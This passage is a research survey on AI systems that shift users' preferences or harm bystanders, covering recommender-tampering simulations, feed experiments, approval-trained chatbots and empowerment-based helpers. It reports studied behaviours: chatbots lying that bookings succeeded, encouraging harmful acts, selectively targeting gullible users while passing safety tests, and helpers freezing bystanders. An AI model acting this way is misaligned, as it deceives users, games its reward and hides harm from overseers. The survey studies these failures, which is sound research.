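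The philosopher L. A. Paul studies *transformative experiences*, which change a person's values. She and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a problem for a popular test of *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options. The test counts a nudge as legitimate if the people it steers judge themselves better off afterwards. But a nudge into parenthood may pass only because parenthood changes what people value. Final reward has the same flaw. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul argued that there is no rational basis for choosing to change oneself in this way. If she is right, a designer has no correct objective to find.

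Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is more optimistic. He compares the problem to that of a government choosing for citizens who disagree. He argues that a person should give weights to her past, present and future selves, then choose the life with the highest weighted average. She owes most of these selves some weight, but may give none to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, works through two cases, using numbers for the value each self places on a whole life.

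| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Those who stay child-free keep their earlier values. Suppose the present self counts three times as much as the future self. In the happy case, parenthood is worth ¾ · 8 + ¼ · 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free, so the nudge is legitimate even though the present self would slightly prefer not to adopt. In the unhappy case, parenthood is worth ¾ · 128 + ¼ · 12 = 99, against 120 for staying child-free, so Pettigrew rejects the nudge even though the person prefers parenthood both before and after.

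The unhappy parent case directly challenges the unambiguously desirable objective. Every self rates adopting above not adopting, so a helper following that objective would push her into a life she values very little. Carroll and colleagues describe their criterion as a generalization of Pettigrew's, but his requires the weighted averages to agree, while theirs requires the separate selves to agree. Which criterion is right depends again on whether the numbers of different selves are comparable. If they are, 12 is far worse than 120. If they aren't, we can say only that each self prefers adopting.

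Pettigrew's weights can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by adding information that the ratings lack. Bob might give his conspiracy-theorist self no weight, while Diana might trust her energized self more than her tired one. If the ratings represent views of the whole course of events, the influence is worth more than doing nothing once the later self has over 55% of the weight.

However, a capable helper can change the later self's enthusiasm as well as its opinions. If the conspiracy theorist rated his new life at 10,000 instead of 100, a weight of just over 1% would be enough. Pettigrew also requires that the person favor the nudge afterwards, judged by her weighted values, but a helper that makes people enthusiastic will usually meet that condition. Unless Bob gives the theorist no weight, weighting offers little protection against a strong optimizer.

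Pettigrew admits that the weights are hard to discover and that many people have never set any. In that case, he would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would set weights favoring it, both before and after being nudged. He objects to giving governments, and perhaps any actor with great power over someone's life, more freedom than this to shape people's ends. Carroll and colleagues add that people might change their weights at each decision and so never follow a consistent plan. They also ask whether weights and ratings can be separated, since Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist.

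### Judging the process

Another approach is to ask how a change came about. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Initial reward can prevent legitimate changes by locking people in. For Ammann, legitimacy depends largely on how far the person directed the change and could have stopped it. If Diana hired the trainer to push her when she is tired, and can dismiss it at any time, her change looks far more legitimate than Bob's.

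*Who's in Charge?* (2026) turns a similar distinction into a rubric for reviewing real chatbot conversations. The rubric doesn't count a change of values as distortion if the user reflects on the chatbot's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her own values. Requiring reflection helps, but the user has that feeling after her values have already changed, and successful manipulation could produce it too.

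Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll and colleagues' model. They consider the unambiguously desirable objective too conservative, because it would often recommend doing nothing in real situations. Their helper instead maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict among her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps how dissatisfied she would be with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. Bob's case easily passes the second limit, because Bob, by then a conspiracy theorist, is delighted with everything that happened. The proposal's other limits, such as those on manipulation, would have to protect him, and somebody has to decide how much influence those allow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population rather than one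 user, and studies how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and a changing environment.

It can be hard to tell which of a person's preferences an AI should follow, even when no helper is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants based their later moral decisions on fewer features of each case than their earlier ones. An AI should follow the later decisions if these participants had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier ones if they had stopped considering all the information.

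## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots

Carroll and colleagues invented the example of the recommender that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but many people believe that real feeds do much the same. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known version of this claim in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a feed that maximizes clicks can change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, as well as show them what they already like. Since people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, the feed may push users toward the extremes.

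Suppose a feed suggests one video per visit. A user wants politics on half her visits and sport on the other half, in no pattern the feed can detect, so she clicks half the time. If she comes to want politics on every visit, she clicks every time. The feed's score then doubles, even though it is no better at finding what she wants.

### Three claims in one charge

Russell accuses feeds of beneficiary tampering, which combines three claims. The *shift* claim is that users' preferences changed. The *cause* claim is that the system changed them, so they would have developed differently with another feed or none. The *score* claim is that the system behaves this way because changing users' preferences raises its score.

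Each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose half of a site's 100 users click on 90% of what it suggests and the other half click on 60%, for an average of 75%. If 40 of the less predictable users leave, the average rises to 85%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as an election campaign. And a feed can change people as a side effect that doesn't improve its performance.

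The score claim is the hardest to test. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines it precisely by comparing the policy a recommender has learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect users' preferences. The recommender counts as exploiting its influence if the two policies ever recommend different things. Experimenters can switch off that influence in a simulation, but not with real people.

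Showing that a system has an incentive to change people doesn't prove that it does so, either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may never act on such an incentive because it had too little data or training. They add that outsiders can hardly monitor a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give for research that could embarrass them.

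### Simulated users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that changing the training procedure can make a system start responding to an incentive. The researchers began with a small game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point at the next step. Agents trained to maximize only their immediate reward almost never cooperated, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, cooperation became common. No learner was optimizing for future reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher rewards when the procedure compared them, so they were copied.

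The same paper simulates a news site where a small neural network predicts which type of article each user will click. The simulation assumes that seeing an article at the top always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users return more often if they like what they see there. Any recommender would therefore cause some shift. With population-based training, predictions improved sooner than with ordinary training, users' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. At equal accuracy, however, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60%, and caused less below that level.

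Within the simulation, this supports the score claim, because selecting for accuracy added to a shift that was already happening. A company that tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the best numbers applies similar selection, even if each version optimizes only for immediate results. We can't tell from the simulation how strong the effect would be in that case.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post she sees tends to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones, up to 75%. The trained recommender used about the first quarter of the session to identify the user's side. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side,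 and in the second half it switched back to the user's own side. It did not use this strategy on centrists, whom the simulation made impossible to polarize.

Suppose each opposing post provokes the user and multiplies the click rate by 1.2. Four of them raise it from 40% to the 75% limit, and the whole session brings in about 20 clicks, compared with 12 if every post is left-wing. A crude rule that picks sources at random for ten posts and then sticks with whichever did best also polarizes the user, but by accident, because about three of those ten posts come from the opposing side. It gets about 16 clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a rule of this kind earned rewards similar to the trained recommender's. A researcher who saw only the polarized users could not tell which system had polarized them. The cause claim is true of both systems, but the score claim is true only of the trained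 recommender.

The strategy depends on the assumption that opposing posts polarize people. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this assumption from research on social media users and describe their version as greatly simplified. If such posts made people more moderate, the recommender would get fewer clicks by showing them.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to Russell's own mechanism. In its simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and users engage more with items whose directions are closer to their own. Users with certain tastes choose more consistently than others, so a feed can get more engagement from them. Users also drift toward tastes that the feed makes easy to satisfy. The table gives total engagement over a session, first as users experienced it and then as two other versions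 of them would have rated the same choices.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By the tastes a random feed would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, scored on all three columns | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% and led users to choose things they would originally have found worthless. The shortsighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less. Scoring the planner on all three columns reduced its engagement by 30% and kept users much closer to their original preferences.

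To use this remedy, a company would have to know how its users' preferences would have developed without its feed. The 2022 paper estimates this with a model trained on past recommendations and clicks. A recommender trained against that model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users. But the researchers chose the setup so that a planning recommender would act on its incentive, and they warn that real users' preferences may change in more complex ways.

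In all three simulations, the user's response to content was programmed in, so the results are not evidence that feeds change real people. They do show that ordinary training methods can find and use such a response if it exists.

### Experiments on real feeds

Randomly assigning people to different feeds directly tests whether the feeds cause polarization, and the largest experiments found no detectable effect. Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one for some of them for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and polarization did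 not change significantly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) cut the posts that some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable change in any of eight measures of attitudes.

Both experiments took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. A 2023 experiment on X, published in *Nature*, suggests that this prior use matters a great deal. LaStoria (2026) recounts in *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms* that the researchers paid volunteers to keep their assigned feed setting. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more and moved toward conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed showed no comparable change.

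The explanation seems to be that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts also appeared in their chronological feeds. If something similar happened on Facebook, turning off the ranking would show no effect even if the ranking had changed people years earlier. This is only a possible reading of the Facebook results.

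The X experiment is good evidence for the shift and cause claims about political opinions, although it found no significant effect on party identification or hostility between the parties. It doesn't establish the score claim. The feed may promote activists because people click on their posts, whether or not those people's opinions change. Supporting Russell would also require evidence that the new opinions made users easier to engage and that the algorithm had learned this.

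In a 2025 study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Moving the posts down made people feel about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel about two points colder. This again supports the shift and cause claims. It does not test the score claim, because the researchers chose the order of the posts without using an engagement score.

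Evidence from YouTube is less favorable to the charge. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) had bots replay the viewing histories of real users, then switch to following the recommendations. On average, the bots then watched less partisan content than the users had gone on to choose, and the difference was greatest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting its partisan history after about 30 of them. Because bots have no preferences, the study can't detect whether recommendations change people's preferences. It does test whether the recommender pulls viewers toward the extremes, and the results showed the opposite for the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

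Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people instead, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on policy attitudes. This counts against the claim that short exposure to recommendations changes people's attitudes, but it is weak evidence about feeds that people use for months.

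Experiments of this kind may also miss an effect on all users. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. Users moved to a chronological feed in an experiment still read posts written to rank well. If those posts affect the treatment and control groups equally, comparing the groups will not reveal this effect.

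### Raising the score without changing anyone

Audits of what a feed selects show what its score rewards. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared ranked and chronological posts for 806 users of Twitter, now X, in early 2023. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them.

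A newer audit, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, found that X's feed favors posts that conflict with users' own values. In the study, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed an extension that recorded their feeds (IT之家, 2026, *斯坦福大学研究*). The researchers suggest that people reply to posts that upset them and that the algorithm learns from those replies (Petrova, 2026, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*). The mismatch was worse for users on the left. X's former head of product said the company had since cut such content by a factor of ten, according to IT之家.

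This is a Goodhart failure but not beneficiary tampering, because the feed raises engagement by using a reaction people already have rather than by changing their values. If anything, it depends on their values staying the same, since a user who came to agree with the posts would have no reason to argue with them. In two experiments with 141 and 250 participants, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users choose how much weight their feed gave to various values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.

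There is decent evidence that at least one real feed has shifted political opinions, and that engagement scores reward content people don't want. These studies measured attitudes, follows and the content of feeds, so they did not test Russell's claim that users' clicks become more predictable.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Researchers can train chatbots themselves and observe the effects of optimizing the score. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small, safety-trained language models and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected ratings on conversations with the latest version and trained it again.

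Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users talked about wanting to take drugs or commit violence, and rated encouragement highly, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It also learned to report that failed flight bookings had succeeded, since the user could not see the error. When users asked political questions, it strongly agreed with them, however extreme their views.

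In one setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette for the first time. The simulation made the experience pleasant, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The chatbot changed what people did because the change raised its score, which comes close to meeting all three claims at once. But Williams and colleagues built the users' reactions into the setting and call this setup unrealistic. In the conversations about drugs and violence, by contrast, the users already wanted what the chatbot encouraged, so it didn't need to change their preferences to gain approval.

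**Targeting a few.** In another version, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. Suppose encouragement raises approval from 30% to 90% among the gullible and lowers it from 80% to 20% among the rest. Average approval is then 79% if the chatbot encourages nobody, 21% if it encourages everybody, and 80.2% if it encourages only the gullible. Targeting the gullible gives the highest average, but the gain over encouraging nobody is only 1.2 points, so a company watching that average would be unlikely to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the behavior either.

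Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by mixing safety data into the training material. This did little, even when safety data made up 75% of the material, and it made the problem harder to see because the chatbot's scores on the standard tests improved. They also had another model remove conversations it judged harmful before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting it led to a subtler strategy. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The household robot that talks its patient out of her trips to the kitchen raises its score in the same way.

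The harm did not require long-term planning, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. It was not significantly worse in exploratory runs with up to ten steps, apparently because training became unstable. The effect also appeared in another family of models, the largest of which was about three times the size of the main model. The main weakness of this evidence is that none of the ratings came from real people.

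Real users' ratings did contribute to a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in tests on a small share of users, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. This is field evidence that an approval score can push a chatbot toward flattery, but OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account does not establish that anyone's preferences shifted.

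In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better. The flattering answers therefore changed these judgments and would also earn a chatbot more approval. The results don't show whether a chatbot earns that approval by changing people's minds or just by agreeing with them.

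Developers can reduce flattery once they measure it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, in early measurements, flattering replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These figures are averages, though, so they would hardly change if a chatbot flattered only a susceptible 2% of users.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

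Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems trying to change people's minds in open debate reliably beat world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts such results with the lack of evidence that AI persuasion is working outside studies.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden persuasion over eight weeks with open persuasion in a single conversation, using the same group of people. They built a chatbot platform, and 3,160 participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.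 The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, though the shift on the full attitude scale just reached statistical significance. The effect was small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people the argument reached.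 The covert argument was also weaker because it was made in passing. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The experiment provides evidence about the cause claim because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. It suggests that occasional covert arguments have little effect. A company that tried harder might have more effect, for example by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. The experiment does not provide evidence about the score claim, because the chatbot was following an instruction and was not rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

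An approval score would probably have discouraged this kind of influence. Participants with the covert version were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Training on their ratings could push a model to stop arguing and start agreeing, as GPT-4o did. The small effect that Velez and colleagues found therefore offers little reassurance about chatbots trained on approval, which push people further in the direction they already lean. To test for beneficiary tampering, researchers would have to let a chatbot learn from real users' ratings for weeks and track whether the users' views shifted in ways that raised those ratings. Williams and colleagues did not attempt this, citing the cost and the ethical problems of training a chatbot to exploit people.

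## Harm to bystanders when one person is helped

Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to make amends. The other person in the conflict had never used the chatbot and had no say in its ratings. Empowerment and goal inference have the same gap. Each scores the helper only by its effect on the person being helped, so a bystander affects the score only by helping or hindering that person.

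### How other people become surroundings

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to everything else. In their example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Knocking over the vase saves a little time and doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot will probably do it. The objective would give the robot no more reason to avoid a person standing in the same place.

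Indifference becomes harmful when people share something scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several valuable attributes and limited resources, where a robot can always increase one attribute by reducing another. The robot's proxy objective includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value.

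Suppose the woman relearning to walk practices in the hall, where her husband repairs bicycles. They have ten hours a day in the hall to divide between them, and each gets a benefit of √h from h hours. If she already has nine hours, the tenth adds 0.16 to her benefit and reduces his by 1. A helper that maximizes only her benefit gives her the tenth hour anyway. The theorem depends on the two of them competing for everything, but some actions help both. For example, the same helper would mop up a wet floor for her sake, and her husband would benefit too.

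### Measuring a bystander's loss

In a short abstract on caregiving, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, pointed out that assistive devices often work around caregivers and relatives, while research on empowerment had assumed one helper and one person. The full paper appeared in November 2025, and its authors have since revised it and retitled it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. It defines *bystander disempowerment* as the drop in a bystander's effective empowerment compared with a reference helper:

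D_B = J_B(reference helper) − J_B(trained helper)

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. Suppose the husband can choose among four rooms when the reference helper is in the house, which gives him 2 bits per step. The trained helper clears the woman's path by pushing a cabinet against two of his doors, leaving him two rooms, or 1 bit per step. Over ten steps without discounting, J_B is 10 bits lower than with the reference helper.

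Older measures of side effects are based on which states remain reachable. If a robot wheeled the husband through all four rooms on its own schedule, his effective empowerment would be zero, but these measures would miss the harm because he would still reach every room.

The paper also proves a condition under which disempowerment must occur. An action is a *tradeoff* if, compared with the reference helper's behavior, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's, each by at least some fixed amount. If the trained helper chooses tradeoffs often enough that the bystander's losses from them exceed the most he could gain from the rest of its behavior, it disempowers him. For example, the condition holds if the trained helper makes six more tradeoffs than the reference helper, each lowering the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, and he can gain at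 most 2 bits elsewhere. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses. It identifies tradeoffs as the actions to look for, but experiments are needed to find out whether training leads a helper to choose them.

### The Disempower-Grid experiments

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests this in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each earn a point by reaching a goal cell, which then reappears elsewhere. Neither person's points depend on the other's. The experiments cover 400 generated layouts and four levels of helper capability.

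| Level | Helper's body | What the helper can do |
|---|---|---|
| Push | In the grid | Push boxes next to it, sometimes into places it cannot get them out of |
| Push and pull | In the grid | Also pull boxes back |
| Move any box | None | Move any box to a neighboring open cell |
| Move any box and freeze | None | Also stop the bystander from moving for a few steps |

One type of helper maximizes the user's empowerment. The other represents goal inference, but it is told the user's goal instead of inferring it. The baseline helper acts at random.

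Helpers disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the helper's capability and objective. The lowest and highest rates both occurred when the helper could freeze the bystander, with 27% for empowerment and 96% for goal inference. More capable helpers were therefore not always more harmful.

These rates count every layout in which the bystander lost something, however little. A helper whose side effects were as often good as bad for the bystander could disempower him in half of all layouts, so a rate of 27% shows that harm is common but not that it is more common than benefit. Such evenly balanced side effects do not easily explain a rate of 96%.

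One of the four ways the helpers disempowered bystanders was by building a bottleneck. In a layout from the paper's earlier version, the helper makes room for the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the bystander's way out of a hallway. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The helper could pull the box back afterwards, but it never does, because it gets no reward for doing so. A helper with a body can also stand on the bystander's goal.

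The third way the helper disempowered a bystander was by leaving him trapped. This counts as disempowerment because the trained helper is compared with one that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free him by accident. The trained helper has no reason to go near him. Compared with a helper that did nothing, it would have taken nothing from him. Amodei and colleagues raised the same difficulty about baselines, noting that a robot is not being passive if it suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box.

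The fourth way was to freeze him.

**Why freezing separates the two objectives.** A helper that knows the user's goal optimizes for one route. Once the boxes are out of her way, only the bystander can still delay her. If he would step in front of her once in 50 steps and delay her by one step each time, freezing him saves her an average of 0.02 steps per step. Even this tiny gain favors freezing him, because the helper incurs no penalty for freezing him anywhere off her route.

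An empowerment helper counts every direction the user could take, so a frozen bystander is an obstacle almost anywhere near her. Suppose she can reach eight cells when a doorway is clear and four when it is blocked. A bystander frozen in the doorway reduces her empowerment from 3 bits to 2, while one who can move will probably get out of the way.

This restraint may depend on how the helper predicts the bystander's movements. The program that estimates the user's empowerment simulates everyone else as moving at random. Suppose the bystander is two cells from the doorway and walking straight toward it. If he instead chose at random at each step among four directions and staying put, he would have a 1/25 chance of being in the doorway after two steps, and the user's expected loss would be about 0.04 bits. Because he is certain to be there, the user will actually lose a full bit. A helper that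 predicted his path correctly would have much more reason to freeze him before he arrived.

This explanation is a hypothesis, but other evidence suggests that empowerment does not rule out freezing. In a hand-built layout from the earlier version, a helper trained only on the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and did so more often as training went on. The more it froze him, the higher the user's empowerment.

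The goal-inference helper had exact information about the user's goal, so none of the harm it did came from a wrong guess. The empowerment helper had no information about her goal and harmed bystanders too. Both helpers' scores leave the bystander out, and a better measure of the user's benefit would not change that. The choice of objective still matters a great deal, as the gap between 27% and 96% shows. It determines which of the bystander's movements get in the helper's way, and so how often harming him raises the helper's score.

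Neither helper had to deceive the user or change what she wanted. Control over something both people needed, such as a hallway, was enough.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious fix is to reward the helper for the bystander's empowerment too. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* calls the sum of the two people's empowerment *joint empowerment*. The paper's earlier version tested this reward on 110 variations of a single hand-built layout, with the goals and a key in different places. A helper maximizing only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This rate is far higher than in generated layouts, probably because the hand-built layout had a hallway that a single box could block. In the other four variations, a goal was in that hallway.

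Joint empowerment largely worked, though the researchers had expected it to fail. In about half of the 106 layouts, the bystander ended up with more empowerment than he had with a random helper, by 2% on average. In the rest, the difference was not significant. He also earned more points, but the user earned significantly fewer than with a helper that assisted only her. In the original layout, at least, both people did better than with a random helper.

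A small example shows where the cost comes from. Suppose the helper has time for one of three actions:

| Action | Change for the user | Change for the bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free the user and block the bystander | +2 bits | −1 bit | +1 |
| Free the user by stepping aside | +2 bits | 0 | +2 |
| Free the bystander | 0 | +2.5 bits | +2.5 |

A helper that counts only the user is indifferent between the first two actions, so it may block the bystander for no reason. A helper that maximizes the sum frees the bystander and leaves the user where she is, even though it was meant to help her. Maximizing the sum does not fully protect the bystander either. If blocking him were the only way to free her, the helper would do it, because a total of +1 is better than 0.

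*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that fits this case better. The agent adds other agents' expected future reward to its own, weighting each agent's reward by a "caring coefficient". In one version, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gains none for improving their position. With equal weights, this rule gives the three actions in the table scores of 1, 2 and 0, so the helper steps aside. If blocking the bystander gained the user 4 bits instead of 2, it would score 3 and the helper would block him, unless the designer gave him a weight above 2. The agent also needs some idea of what the others value.

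To compute joint empowerment, the helper must also know what actions each bystander can take, which seems unrealistic in a hospital corridor. Adding up the bits is only one way to combine people's power, and the next section discusses fairer ones, such as the one in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

The term "joint empowerment" comes from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), where it means a different quantity, the information that everyone's actions together carry into the next state. That quantity can be high when no individual has any control. For example, suppose a lamp is on only if exactly one of two people has a switch up, and neither can see the other's switch. If each sets their own at random, the two settings together give 1 bit of information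 about the lamp, fully determining its state, but either setting alone gives no information about it. The sum of their separate empowerments is zero, so the sum is the better choice for protecting a bystander.

### From small grids to shared workplaces

The grid experiments change only the helper, so they can show that its training caused the bystander's loss, but not how often this would happen in a home or an office. The grids are five cells by five, and empowerment is calculated only three steps ahead. The user starts out boxed in, which gives the helper a reason to move boxes, and in such a small space a moved box easily ends up in somebody's way.

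The people in the grid also follow fixed rules, planning the shortest route to their goals and never adapting to the helper. A real husband would push the cabinet aside, complain, or ask his wife to tell the robot to move it. These reactions would often reduce the harm, but he might also stop using the hall, and then the loss would persist even after the robot cleared the way.

A bystander's empowerment is only a proxy for how he fares. If he can reach eight rooms and the helper blocks one, his empowerment drops from 3 bits to 2.8, whether that room is a closet or the only bathroom. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that empowerment can be high even when a person can attain none of their goals. If somebody secretly swapped the signs on the eight doors so that every choice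 led the bystander to the wrong room, his choice would still determine which room he entered, so his empowerment would stay the same.

Current AI agents harm third parties in simulated offices. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 ordinary requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one task, a manager wants to book a meeting about putting an employee on a performance improvement plan. An agent that puts the reason in the calendar entry does what the manager asked but reveals the plan to the whole company. Asking the user for a decision counted as safe. GPT-6 Astra avoided unsafe actions in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%.

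The benchmark does not test the grid results, because its agents were not maximizing anyone's empowerment and some of their unsafe actions harmed the user rather than a colleague. Its tasks are also harder than typical office work, because Li and colleagues built them from examples on which an earlier model had failed two times out of three. But the differences between models suggest that developers can reduce such harm considerably.

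Much of the harm in offices and homes involves information rather than movement, and the grids leave information out. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that came to involve other people. Some assistants confused one speaker with another or obeyed people who had no authority to give orders. Others combined a user's emails and calendar entries to infer sensitive facts about friends who had never used the assistant. Of the 118 risks the review identified, only 32 had a remedy that anyone had built or tested.

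## Inequity aversion and levelling down

Joint empowerment, the sum of two people's empowerment, gives a helper no reason to favor whoever has less. If the woman relearning to walk can reach two rooms and her husband can reach sixteen, one more bit of empowerment counts the same for either of them. A designer who finds this unfair could subtract a penalty for the gap between them. The helper could then raise its score by clearing her way to more rooms or by locking some of his, and locking a door is usually easier than helping someone walk. Locking his rooms would be an example of what philosophers call *levelling down*, reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains.

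### Envy and guilt as weights

The best-known formula for inequity aversion comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share money fairly in some experiments and act selfishly in others. For player i facing player j, with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, they proposed

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

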